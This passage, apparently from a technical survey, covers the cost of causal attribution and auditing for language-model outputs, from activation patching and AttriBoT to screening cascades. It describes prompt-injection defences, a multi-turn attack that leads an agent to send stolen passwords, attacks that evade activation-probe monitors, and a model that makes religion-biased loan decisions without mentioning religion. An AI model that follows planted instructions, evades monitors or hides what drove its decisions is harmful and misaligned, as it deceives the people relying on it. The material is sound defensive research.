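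A budget 125 times larger raised the agent's success rate from 17% to 78%, but the agent still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of its attempts. A written five-step procedure had more effect on how agents experimented. With it, three models went from no controlled experiments to between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt, with success rates of 40% to 87%. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without instructions and found the right causes every time. A conventional statistical procedure found them in 299 of 300 trials by screening the candidates, running one controlled comparison for each, and applying a standard significance test.

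Finding the retrieved passages behind an answer should be easier in one respect than finding the internal components behind it. Deleting a passage does not change the text of the others, so leave-one-out is already a controlled experiment, whereas changing an early attention head also changes what later ones receive. For retrieved passages, an operator has little reason to pay an agent to choose masks when a script can do it. An agent may be more useful for judging how to divide a context into units, or for reading the passages the script has identified.

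## Can cheaper measurements replace most of the interventions?

Every method so far reduces the number of interventions, but each intervention still takes a run of the model. An investigator can also predict an intervention's effect from a gradient, a smaller model or the model's own attention weights. Some of these predictions take less computation than a single scoring pass. The predictions are sometimes wrong, and whether the errors affect the operator's conclusions depends on how the operator combines predictions with real interventions.

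### Activation patching

For a model's internal components, the usual intervention is *activation patching*, the swap described earlier, which overwrites one activation with its value on a reference prompt. Kramár and colleagues use the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", which a model should complete with "Spain", and a reference prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. If "Spain" becomes much less probable after the swap, the model was using something in that component that distinguishes the two prompts. The effect of component $n$ is

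$$I(n)=L\bigl(x \mid n\leftarrow n(x')\bigr)-L(x),$$

where $x$ is the first prompt, $x'$ the reference prompt, $n(x')$ the component's activation on that prompt and $L$ the measured quantity, such as the negative log-probability of "Spain".

The reference prompt determines which components the test can find. A component that detects a question about countries has much the same activation for Barcelona and Beijing, so swapping that activation changes little, even if the model's answer depends on the component. To audit a bad answer, an operator could use the same prompt with the suspicious passage replaced as the reference.

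At one pass each, testing the 2.7 billion neuron positions mentioned earlier would take all of the daily budget of 100,000 passes for about 74 years.

### Replacing the swap with a gradient

Let $a$ be the component's activation on the first prompt and $a'$ its activation on the reference prompt. Let $g(z)$ be the value of $L$ when the component has activation $z$ and the rest of the model runs normally on the first prompt. The effect of the swap is then $g(a')-g(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function $g$ with its tangent at $a$:

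$$g(a')\approx g(a)+(a'-a)^{\top}\nabla g(a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad I(n)\approx(a'-a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

The first factor requires one forward pass on each prompt. The second is a derivative. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes it for all components in one backward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for all 2.7 billion positions. This method is called *attribution patching*, or AtP.

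It works well as long as $g$ is nearly linear between $a$ and $a'$. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which it misses large effects.

In the first, the activation starts on a flat part of the curve. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, computed from a score. In an invented example, a token's score is 6 on the first prompt and −1 after the swap. If no other score changes, the token's weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269. But the slope at a score of 6 is only 0.00247, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.017, about a fortieth of the real one. AtP\*, the improved version that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads adds less computation than two forward passes.

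The other problem is cancellation, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −4.95 for that effect and 0.05 for the total, which is a tenth of the true value. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the opposing effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct one.

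Kramár and colleagues tested this on open Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compared methods by how many passes each needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain AtP did better than patching random subsets or blocks of components, and the repairs found effects that it had missed. The methods were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated prompts. These comparisons test only how well the methods rank components, so they do not show whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

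Since the estimates can be wrong, Kramár and colleagues use them only to decide what to patch first. They go down the ranking and test each component by actually patching it, which exposes any that AtP\* ranked too high. They never test the components that it ranked too low, so to put an upper bound on how large these missed effects could be, they patch random subsets of all the components outside the top of the ranking. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average of those that don't, then calculate the largest true effect statistically compatible with the difference.

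The result is an upper limit at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%, not a guarantee. It assumes that effects are roughly additive and measurements are close to normally distributed. Two missed components that matter only together could easily violate the first assumption.

### When the exact measurement loses

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares such methods on the same tasks and models. A method ranks a model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top fraction, patches everything else, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains:

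$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{kept part})-m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in score between the right answer and the answer to the reference prompt. The benchmark repeats this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One summary score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. The table gives this score for some of the methods. The first two columns are for the task of identifying who received an object, and the last is for multiple-choice questions.

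| How the method scores connections | GPT-2, recipient | Qwen-2.5, recipient | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each one | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| One gradient | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gradients at five points | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The method in the last row, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts instead of using only the starting point. This helps when the curve is flat at the start. In the example with scores of 6 and −1, the average slope at the midpoints of five equal steps predicts a fall of 0.737, close to the real fall of 0.729.

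Exact patching was the worst of the three real methods on Qwen-2.5, a model with only half a billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also point out that exact patching measures each connection separately, while the benchmark removes many at once. So exact measurements of individual connections can be less useful than approximate ones averaged over more data. Exact patching took too long to run on the two larger models in the benchmark.

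The current leader on the benchmark learns its scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, start with a score of zero for every component and repeat four steps:

1. Choose at random how many components to keep, $k$.
2. Turn each score $s_i$ into a weight $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
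3. Run the model with each activation mixed from the two prompts, in proportion to its weight.
4. Change the scores slightly in the direction that makes the original answer more likely.

Because $k$ changes at every step, the final ranking has to work for both small and large selections. The first update is equivalent to a gradient estimate at the mixed activations, and later updates can correct that estimate for components that act together.

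In September 2026 the method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses the area under the faithfulness curve, not the distance measure in the table. Higher is better on the leaderboard, but a selection that reproduced the whole model exactly at every size would score only about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected parts prefer the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. On the table's distance measure, the same selections would score at least 4.6, much worse than random ones.

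Arora and colleagues criticise the leaderboard score because very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide failures at others, and because large selections dominate it. They propose measuring how often the selected part still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, giving more weight to small selections. By that measure, their method ranks first or close behind integrated gradients.

For an operator, the main limitation is that the method learns a separate ranking for each task. Arora and colleagues used 5,000 training steps in their extended tests, each with a backward pass, so it makes more sense to use the method for a recurring type of failure than for every bad answer. The rankings carry over between some related tasks. For example, the same two attention heads rank highly for subtraction, addition and arithmetic with months.

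### Smaller models and cached computation

AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, approximates leave-one-out scores for passages or sentences in the context. It combines several shortcuts.

The safest way to save computation is *caching*. A language model computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every token in each attention layer, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the investigator removes passage 120, the keys and values up to the end of passage 119 stay the same, and the model can reuse them. Over all 200 removals, this saves about half of the computation. The measured speedup was 1.6 times, which would raise the number of answers the operator can cover with leave-one-out from 497 to about 800 a day. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. Coin-toss masks benefit much less, because the first passage they remove is on average the second one in the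 context.

Another shortcut is to remove whole groups first and look inside only the most important ones. In tests on questions about several Wikipedia articles, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. If the 200 passages come from 20 documents and the operator keeps the top four, this takes 21 passes on the full context and 41 on a context one fifth as long, equivalent to about 29 full passes.

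Using a smaller model of the same family to score the larger model's answer saves the most compute. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with a 70-billion-parameter model's own leave-one-out scores, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also prune the context, so that the large model only scores the passages that remain. When Liu and colleagues kept the ten sentences that the 8-billion model scored highest, these included 85% of the sentences with unusually large scores in the 70-billion model.

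If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, 201 passes of the 8-billion-parameter model equal 23 passes of the large model. Testing the top ten passages in the full context adds 11 passes of the large model, for a total of 34. This is close to the 36 that Wainwright's formula gives for the LASSO, so for 200 passages the small model has no clear advantage in computation. A 1-billion-parameter model reduces the total to about 14, but its ranking is less reliable.

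Combining the shortcuts made AttriBoT over 300 times faster than leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues judged its accuracy mainly by how well it recovered the large model's highest leave-one-out scores on three question-answering datasets. On this test, AttriBoT gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computing time than ContextCite, attention weights or gradients, but the test favors a method designed to imitate leave-one-out. Because AttriBoT imitates leave-one-out, it also misses duplicates.

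### Training once on past ablations

ContextCite fits a new surrogate to every answer, and so does ProxySPEX with its trees. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead train one surrogate for a model and reuse it. Their method, AT2, predicts the score of passage $i$ from the attention that each head pays to it while the model writes the answer:

$$\tau_i=\sum_{h}\theta_h A_h(i)$$

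$A_h(i)$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient that AT2 learns for that head. Some heads attend to the words that the answer uses, while others attend to seemingly unrelated text, so a plain average over all heads can be misleading. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples, with 32 random ablations measured for each. AT2 adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between its predictions and the measured results.

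This training takes 64,000 passes, or 64% of one day's budget. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the service must recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 answers, training and scoring together take less compute than running 32 ablations per answer. Once training is done, the daily budget would cover about 200,000 answers, which is still only 2% of the traffic.

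On four question-answering and summarisation datasets, AT2 was about as accurate as surrogates fitted to each answer with many ablations, as measured by the linear datamodeling score and the drop in log-probability after removing the top five units. AT2 also worked for tracing a conclusion back to a model's written reasoning. Training on a general collection of instructions gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the task itself, which suggests that an operator would not need separate coefficients for every topic. But these were all ordinary tasks, and a planted instruction might affect an answer through heads that rarely matter in normal text. AT2 would then have learned little about those heads.

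*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026, covers the case where an outsider can see only a model's text, not its attention weights or log-probabilities. The method trains a small network to distinguish real pairs of prompts and answers from mismatched ones. The network gives each pair an *energy*, which is low when the prompt and answer fit together. A second network then learns to choose the prompt sentences that fit a given sentence of the answer.

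Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model, and each later explanation takes none. The paper says that this breaks even after 20 prompts, but the comparison is with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt. The prompts average about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out would take 16 runs, and the break-even point would be 1,250 prompts. (Leave-one-out needs log-probabilities or some other way to judge each new answer.)

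To test the explanations, the researchers gave the model only the selected sentences and checked how much of the target sentence's content survived. They then removed the selected sentences, repeated the check, and took the difference between the two results. The table shows the results for biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, using two ways of judging what survived.

| Method | Does the new text imply the target sentence? | Log-probability of the target sentence |
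|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Matching similar words | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Energy-based method | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| LIME, 1,000 queries | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The method nearly matches LIME on the first measure, but simple word matching does far better on the second, which is closer to the value function used for causal probes. The paper fairly describes its approach as observational rather than causal, because the network learns which sentences usually accompany similar answers. It could therefore miss a sentence that caused the answer in an unusual way, which is the kind of case an auditor most wants to find.

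### Asking about one part of an action

An AI agent's action can have several explanations. When an agent cancels a flight reservation, a policy may explain why it was allowed to cancel, while an earlier message from the user supplied the reservation number. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input.

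A September 2026 method uses a small open model to read the agent's history and compare the real action with an alternative that leaves out whatever the question is about. If the question is about a reservation number, for example, the alternative is an action without that number. The gradient of this comparison shows which parts of the history it is most sensitive to, and the method then gives more weight to parts whose words resemble those in the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 41 to 64 forward passes for methods that remove parts of the history.

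The full system uses three small models with two to three billion parameters, and a language model to resolve disagreements about the source. It identified the right source in 64.5% of 1,041 test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole history. The system took 7.4 seconds per question, 30% less time than the fastest commercial model in the comparison. The ranking changed when the question changed, as it should.

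The correct source here is the one annotators marked, and nobody checked whether removing it would have changed the action. Some small models ranked the sources better than the model that had taken the action. A reader can often tell which policy justifies a cancellation without knowing whether the agent considered it. To make a causal claim, the operator would still have to delete the top candidate from the history and rerun the agent's model, which takes at most two scoring passes per candidate.

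### Correcting the cheap score

Ranking candidates with a small model and testing only the top ones by intervention works well for finding causes in a single answer, but it doesn't measure the effects of lower-ranked candidates. If the small model's top ten has an 85% chance of including each of three harmful passages, and the misses are independent, it includes all three only 61% of the time. After ten tests, the operator has accurate effects for ten passages but can't tell from them whether a harmful passage was left out.

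Testing ten of the other 190 passages at random would find a particular missed passage only about 5% of the time. The two checks used to decide when to stop an adaptive search are more useful. If the answer disappears when the operator keeps only the top ten passages, it depends on something outside them. If the answer survives when the operator deletes only those ten, something else, such as a duplicate, can replace them.

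When the operator wants an average instead of a list of causes, there is a way to use the cheap score without inheriting its bias. Suppose that many answers use passages from one website, and the operator wants to know how strongly these passages affect the answers on average. Let $Y$ be the drop in log-probability when the deployed model loses the passage, and $X$ the same drop in a small model. The operator measures both on $m$ randomly chosen answers and also knows $\mu_X$, the small model's average over all the answers. The *control-variate estimator* is

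$$\hat\mu=\bar Y-\beta\,(\bar X-\mu_X).$$

Suppose the small model's average is 2.0 over all answers but 2.3 in the sample, and the deployed model's average in the sample is 3.1. The sample evidently contains answers on which the website has an unusually strong effect. With $\beta=1.2$, the corrected estimate is $3.1-1.2\times0.3=2.74$. The small model's average of 2.0 is much too low, but the formula uses only the difference between the small model's two averages. That difference is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\beta$.

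A good choice of $\beta$ makes the estimate more precise. If $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation, the variance is

$$\frac1m\left(\sigma_Y^2-2\beta\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y+\beta^2\sigma_X^2\right).$$

It is smallest when $\beta=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_X$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{m}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the factor $1-\rho^2$ is 0.19, so the operator needs about a fifth as many real interventions for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so the operator still needs three quarters as many. The operator can estimate $\beta$ from earlier audits. Estimating it from the same sample introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

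Running the small model also takes computation. Estimating $\mu_X$ from its results on $M$ answers adds $\rho^2\sigma_Y^2/M$ to the variance. The table applies the formula to the correlations from AttriBoT, again assuming that computation is proportional to model size, and splits the budget optimally between the two models.

| Small model, for a target with 70 billion parameters | Correlation | Reduction in real interventions | Reduction in total computation |
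|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.94 | 8.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.88 | 4.4 times | 3.0 times |

The smaller model is less accurate but saves more overall because it can run on many more answers. AT2's scores should take even less compute once its training is complete. The estimator is standard in statistics, but nobody in the work described here has tried it on causal probes. The correlations come from sentences in one dataset of ordinary questions, and they could be much lower for a particular website or for answers under attack. The operator can calculate the correlation from the sample, which contains both measurements.

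The same correction works within one answer if the quantity is an average. To estimate a Shapley value, for example, the operator could run thousands of random orders on the small model and a few dozen on the large one. This gives an unbiased estimate for each passage the operator examines, even if the small model's own estimate for that passage is wrong.

### Reusing what an audit has found

Bad answers often share a cause, such as a poisoned page that the service retrieves repeatedly. Suppose one page caused 40 of the day's 100 bad answers. The first audit takes 48 passes, including the checks. For each of the other 39 answers, the operator can test that page directly by measuring the answer with and without it. This takes two passes per answer, or 78 in total instead of 1,872. The operator should still run both passes for each answer, because a page that caused one bad answer may have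 had no effect on another.

Results about the model itself, including AT2's coefficients and the rankings from Matryoshka attribution, also carry over from one answer to the next, but only for one version of the model. Retraining the model can change which heads matter, and it makes every stored key and value unusable because the new weights would produce different ones. Retraining AT2 once a month would take about 2% of the operator's budget, and once a week about 9%.

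The old coefficients' loss of accuracy will depend on the update, so it is worth measuring. Testing 20 answers with 32 ablations each takes 640 passes and shows whether the predictions still correlate with real effects. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the control-variate estimate remains unbiased once the operator adjusts $\beta$, but it needs about 2.7 times as many interventions for the same precision. An operator who keeps testing the top ten from an equally outdated ranking will miss more of the causes without any warning.

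## Which outputs should be audited?

Even AT2, which predicts scores from attention weights, would cover only 2% of the traffic in the running example. The operator therefore has to choose which answers to audit, and a good choice depends on what they want to learn.

### Is the answer bad, and what caused it?

Causal probes mainly show what caused an answer, not whether the answer is bad. In the glue-on-pizza example, deleting the joke made the answer far less probable, but deleting a correct recipe would do the same to a correct answer. Most good answers to questions about retrieved documents depend strongly on some passage, so an operator who treated strong influence as a warning sign would flag most of the traffic.

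Influence is more informative when an AI agent is about to do something risky. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The defence runs causal probes only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or executing code. It then uses leave-one-out to measure how much the action depends on the user's request and on each tool result. If any tool result has more influence than the request, a language model cleans that result and the agent decides again. With ten tool results, the check takes 12 passes, which a smaller model can run. On a benchmark where the attacker adapts to the conversation, the defence cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 74% to 71%.

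Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested what such an influence score measures. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user may give Alice's account number, or the agent may have to look it up with a banking tool. The transfer is the same either way, and the user has authorised it. Yet in all 24 matched cases, moving the required detail from the request to a tool result made the action look more like an attack, with both scoring models. On average, this change moved the score further than an actual violation did, such as sending the money to someone else. Ahad and colleagues had no code for the score and rebuilt it from its published description, so the original's numbers may differ somewhat, but the problem does not depend on such details. A causal probe shows where the account number came from, and deciding whether the tool was allowed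 to supply it requires a separate rule.

Causal probes can still expose a problem that nobody would notice by reading the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of loan applications, university applications and CVs that differed in one respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. It called the same debt-to-income ratio too high in one answer and acceptable in the other, and did not mention religion in either.

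A single pair is weak evidence, because a model's decisions vary from run to run. So Arcuschin and colleagues counted how many pairs flipped in each direction. The two counts should be about equal if the sentence has no effect. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which is about 92 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

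Testing every suspected factor on every application would take many runs, so the method starts with 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. It drops factors that have almost no chance of reaching significance and stops early when the evidence is already overwhelming. Checking the data repeatedly can produce false discoveries, so the method uses a very strict threshold at first. For a single factor tested at the 5% level, the p-value must be below about 0.0001 after a quarter of the data and below 0.006 after half. Stopping early saved about a third of the model calls.

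To find hidden influences of this kind, an operator has to select outputs by type of decision, such as all loan approvals, because each answer looks reasonable by itself. For most other failures, it makes sense to find the bad answers first and then run causal probes on them.

### How many random audits it takes

The simplest way to find bad answers is to audit some at random. If a share $p$ of all answers is bad, the chance that $N$ random audits include none of them is $(1-p)^N$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 5%:

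$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac3p$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A failure that affects one answer in a hundred takes about 300 audits to find. In the running example, where one answer in 100,000 is bad, it takes about 300,000. If an audit takes 40 passes (36 for the LASSO fit and four for checks), the daily budget covers 2,500 audits, so the operator would need 120 days.

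By the same formula, if $N$ audits find no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/N$. After a full day of 2,500 clean audits, that limit is 0.12%, which still allows up to 12,000 bad answers a day.

Neither result depends on how many answers the service gives, so random audits work well for common failures. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) uses them to check whether a company runs the model it sells, rather than a smaller or less precise one, and whether it bills for the right number of tokens. The auditor poses as a customer and asks for a cryptographic proof after receiving the answer. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, so proving every answer is impractical. The paper assumes that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on only a few would save it little money.

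Their audit can miss a dishonest answer. If it recognises only a share $d$ of the bad answers it examines, and $\eta$ is the acceptable chance of finding nothing, the number of audits becomes

$$N=\frac{\ln\eta}{\ln(1-pd)}.$$

With $p=0.1$, $d=0.01$ and $\eta=0.05$, this gives about 3,000 attempts, so even an audit that misses 99 of every 100 bad answers is good enough here. In the running example, bad answers are 10,000 times rarer than Guo and colleagues assume, so an audit that recognises 90% of them needs 333,000 attempts. Guo and colleagues' proofs also concern only how the company computed an answer. A company that faithfully runs the advertised model passes even if the model's answers are harmful.

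False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. Guo and colleagues estimate that their test wrongly flags an honest answer less than once in 100,000 times. If the operator's audit instead wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, 300,000 random audits would turn up about 3,000 false alarms and three bad answers.

### Screening all the traffic

A screen raises the share of bad answers among those the operator audits. If it flags a share $f$ of the traffic and catches a share $r$ of the bad answers, a flagged answer is $r/f$ times as likely to be bad as a random one. If a screen catches 80% of bad answers by flagging 0.1% of the traffic, auditing flagged answers finds on average 800 times as many bad answers per audit as auditing random ones.

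Activation classifiers are well suited to choosing which outputs to audit because the model has already computed the activations they use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The classifiers need about a millionth of the computation of the language models they were compared with. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best classifier caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

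Since the two approaches make different mistakes, McKenzie and colleagues combined them. The classifier scores every conversation, and a language model rereads those the classifier is least certain about. They measure uncertainty by how close a score is to the median, because the classifier's scores are not reliable probabilities. The final score for a reread conversation is the average of the classifier's score and the language model's. For the same amount of computation, the combination did better than either method alone.

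Google has put activation classifiers into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompt that scores below a lower threshold counts as harmless, one that scores above an upper threshold counts as an attack, and a language model judges those in between. In the best configuration, the language model judged only about 8% of the prompts. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, although the error bars are wide, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. (The saving is larger than 8% suggests, presumably because the prompts it passed on were shorter than average.)

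The paper mainly addresses how classifiers fail when traffic differs from their training data. A classifier that was trained on short prompts and averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A version that uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3%. But it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories and 26% of attacks spread over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and 14% of these, respectively.

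For agents, it is better to select whole conversations than single answers, because a user can spread an attack over many messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a user who splits a harmful goal into small requests. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, agrees to send it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Many of the messages in between look innocent on their own, so a screen that scores single answers could easily miss the plan.

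A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it evaluates. When the attack came from a planted instruction, monitors that evaluated the conversation's content did barely better than chance, while those that evaluated the agent's own actions separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly. When a user had split up the request, even the monitors that evaluated actions were poor at raising the alarm at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a threshold that flags up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be up to a million a day for the operator.

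In a cascade, a later check only helps with the cases that reach it. Ahad and colleagues give an example in AttriGuard, another defence against prompt injection. AttriGuard reruns the agent with weakened external text, allows a proposed action if the rerun produces the same action, and reviews the others more closely. The review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but 57.5% of them were allowed without review, compared with 29.2% of authorised actions. As a result, AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones.

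### Sending on the cases that a second check would correct

Uncertainty is a crude reason for a second check. The first classifier may be uncertain about a case that the second model gets wrong as well, or certain about a case that the second model would correct. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore estimate directly how much the second check would help. For an input $x$ with the true label $y$, they define the *delegation value* as

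$$v(x,y)=P_{\text{second}}(y\mid x)-P_{\text{first}}(y\mid x),$$

the probability that the second model gives to the correct label minus the probability that the first classifier gives to it.

In one example, the input is a wrist scan report that GPT-4o had labelled low-stakes. The activation classifier gives this label a probability of 0.95 and the second model gives it a probability near 0, so the delegation value is −0.95 and a second check would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. In another example, someone asks how to damage a car. The classifier confidently labels this low-stakes and the second model correctly labels it high-stakes, so the value is nearly +1. Selecting by uncertainty would have sent the wrist scan report to the second model, but not the question about the car.

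The true label is unknown when a new input arrives. Pona and colleagues therefore train another small classifier, on the same activations, to predict $v$ from past cases where they know the label. The system calls the second model whenever the prediction exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The remaining problem is to choose $\lambda$ so that the calls stay within the budget. If $R(\lambda)$ is the share of all future traffic that the system sends on and $\alpha$ is the largest share the operator can afford, the method guarantees

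$$\Pr\bigl(R(\lambda)\le\alpha\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small probability of failure, such as 10%. To achieve this, it goes through the possible thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive, using a sample of traffic set aside for this purpose. At each threshold, a statistical test checks whether the sample rules out a rate above $\alpha$. The method stops at the first threshold that fails and chooses among those that passed. It can also guarantee a minimum accuracy instead, and then tries to make as few calls as possible.

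In 500 random trials with a budget of 30%, the method exceeded the budget in 3% to 4% of cases, within the permitted 10%. When Pona and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 80%, the method fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for a simpler rule that trusted the accuracy measured on the sample without a test. However, in about a third of the trials, the method found no threshold it could certify.

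All these guarantees assume that the sample and the future traffic are independent draws from the same distribution. A new type of attack or an update to the model breaks this assumption. The operator can detect a broken budget guarantee by counting the calls, but needs correct labels for some of the new traffic to detect a broken accuracy guarantee.

Pona and colleagues compared their method with selection by uncertainty at a budget of 35%, using a strong second model with 27 billion parameters and a weak one with one billion. They measured accuracy and AUROC, which is the chance that a random high-stakes input scores higher than a random low-stakes one.

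| Second model | Gain in AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Weak | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

The weak model is usually worse than the classifier it is supposed to correct, so the main benefit in this case comes from not calling it. The method was allowed to send it 80% of the inputs but sent only about 35%.

These gains are useful, but the test conditions were very different from those in the running example. Half of the test inputs were high-stakes, and the smallest budget tested was 5% of the traffic, whereas the operator's 2,500 audits cover 0.025%.

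### The model's own uncertainty

A screen can also use the probabilities the model computes as it writes. The *entropy* of these probabilities is high when many tokens were plausible at each step. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four small open models 200 questions, half of which had no true answer, such as questions about invented diseases. They then checked the 10%, 20% or 30% of answers that looked most suspicious and replaced any fabrications with an admission that the system could not answer. Without checks, 75.8% of the answers were right. The figures in the column for random selection are calculated by assuming that each check of a wrong answer corrects it.

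| Answers checked | Random selection | By length | By entropy | Entropy, with citations looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

At the 10% budget, 59 of every 100 checks led to a correction when outputs were selected by entropy, compared with at most 24 when they were selected at random. Checking the outputs with the lowest stated confidence would have been worse than random selection, because the models' stated confidence was higher for fabrications than for true answers.

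Entropy fails in the same way on citations. Fabricated citations had lower entropy than real ones because a model can fluently invent a reference such as a surname and a year, while a real one requires specific details that it may not have memorized well. A screen based on entropy would therefore send the real citations to the auditor. Checking whether the source exists solves this problem. A similar failure seems likely with poisoned passages, although Mason and Anand did not test them. A model that copies a false statement from its context assigns high probability to the next word, so the answer could have low entropy and the screen could miss it.

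### What screening does for causal probes

All these cascades use the additional computation for a second classification. Using them to choose which answers get causal probes is an extrapolation. The $r/f$ calculation still applies, because it does not depend on what the operator does with a flagged answer. The measured benefits of a particular cascade may not carry over, because a second classification can correct a verdict, while a causal probe only explains an answer.

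An operator could adapt the delegation value by predicting how likely an audit is to find a removable cause. But this would require many past audits of bad answers as training data, and Pona and colleagues had a much easier target to learn. Google's production system uses activation classifiers, while the results for CausalArmor and those that Ahad and colleagues report for AttriGuard come from benchmarks. In the same line of research, *AgentSentry* (2026) compares the action an agent proposes with what the agent would do if only the tool result were different, and uses the comparison to repair the context so that the task can continue.

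In the running example, suppose a screen flags 10,000 of the day's 10 million answers, or 0.1%, and these include 80 of the 100 bad ones. An operator who audits 2,500 of the flagged answers will find about 20 bad ones. Auditing 2,500 answers chosen at random from all 10 million would find an average of 0.025 bad answers a day, or one every 40 days.

The table compares this invented screen with two real ones. The real screens' figures for the operator's traffic are only a rough guide because they are based on error rates that the researchers measured on their own tasks.

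| Screen | Flagged answers | Bad answers among them | Found in 2,500 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.025 |
| High-stakes classifier (McKenzie and colleagues) | 100,000 | 43 | 1.1 |
| Gemini classifier, short prompts | 70,000 | 91 | 3.3 |
| Invented screen | 10,000 | 80 | 20 |

The Gemini classifier catches more than the invented screen, but it flags 0.7% of harmless prompts, which is too many when only one answer in 100,000 is bad. A stricter threshold would flag fewer answers but also catch fewer bad ones. The invented screen is therefore rather optimistic for a single classifier, though a cascade may come closer to matching it.

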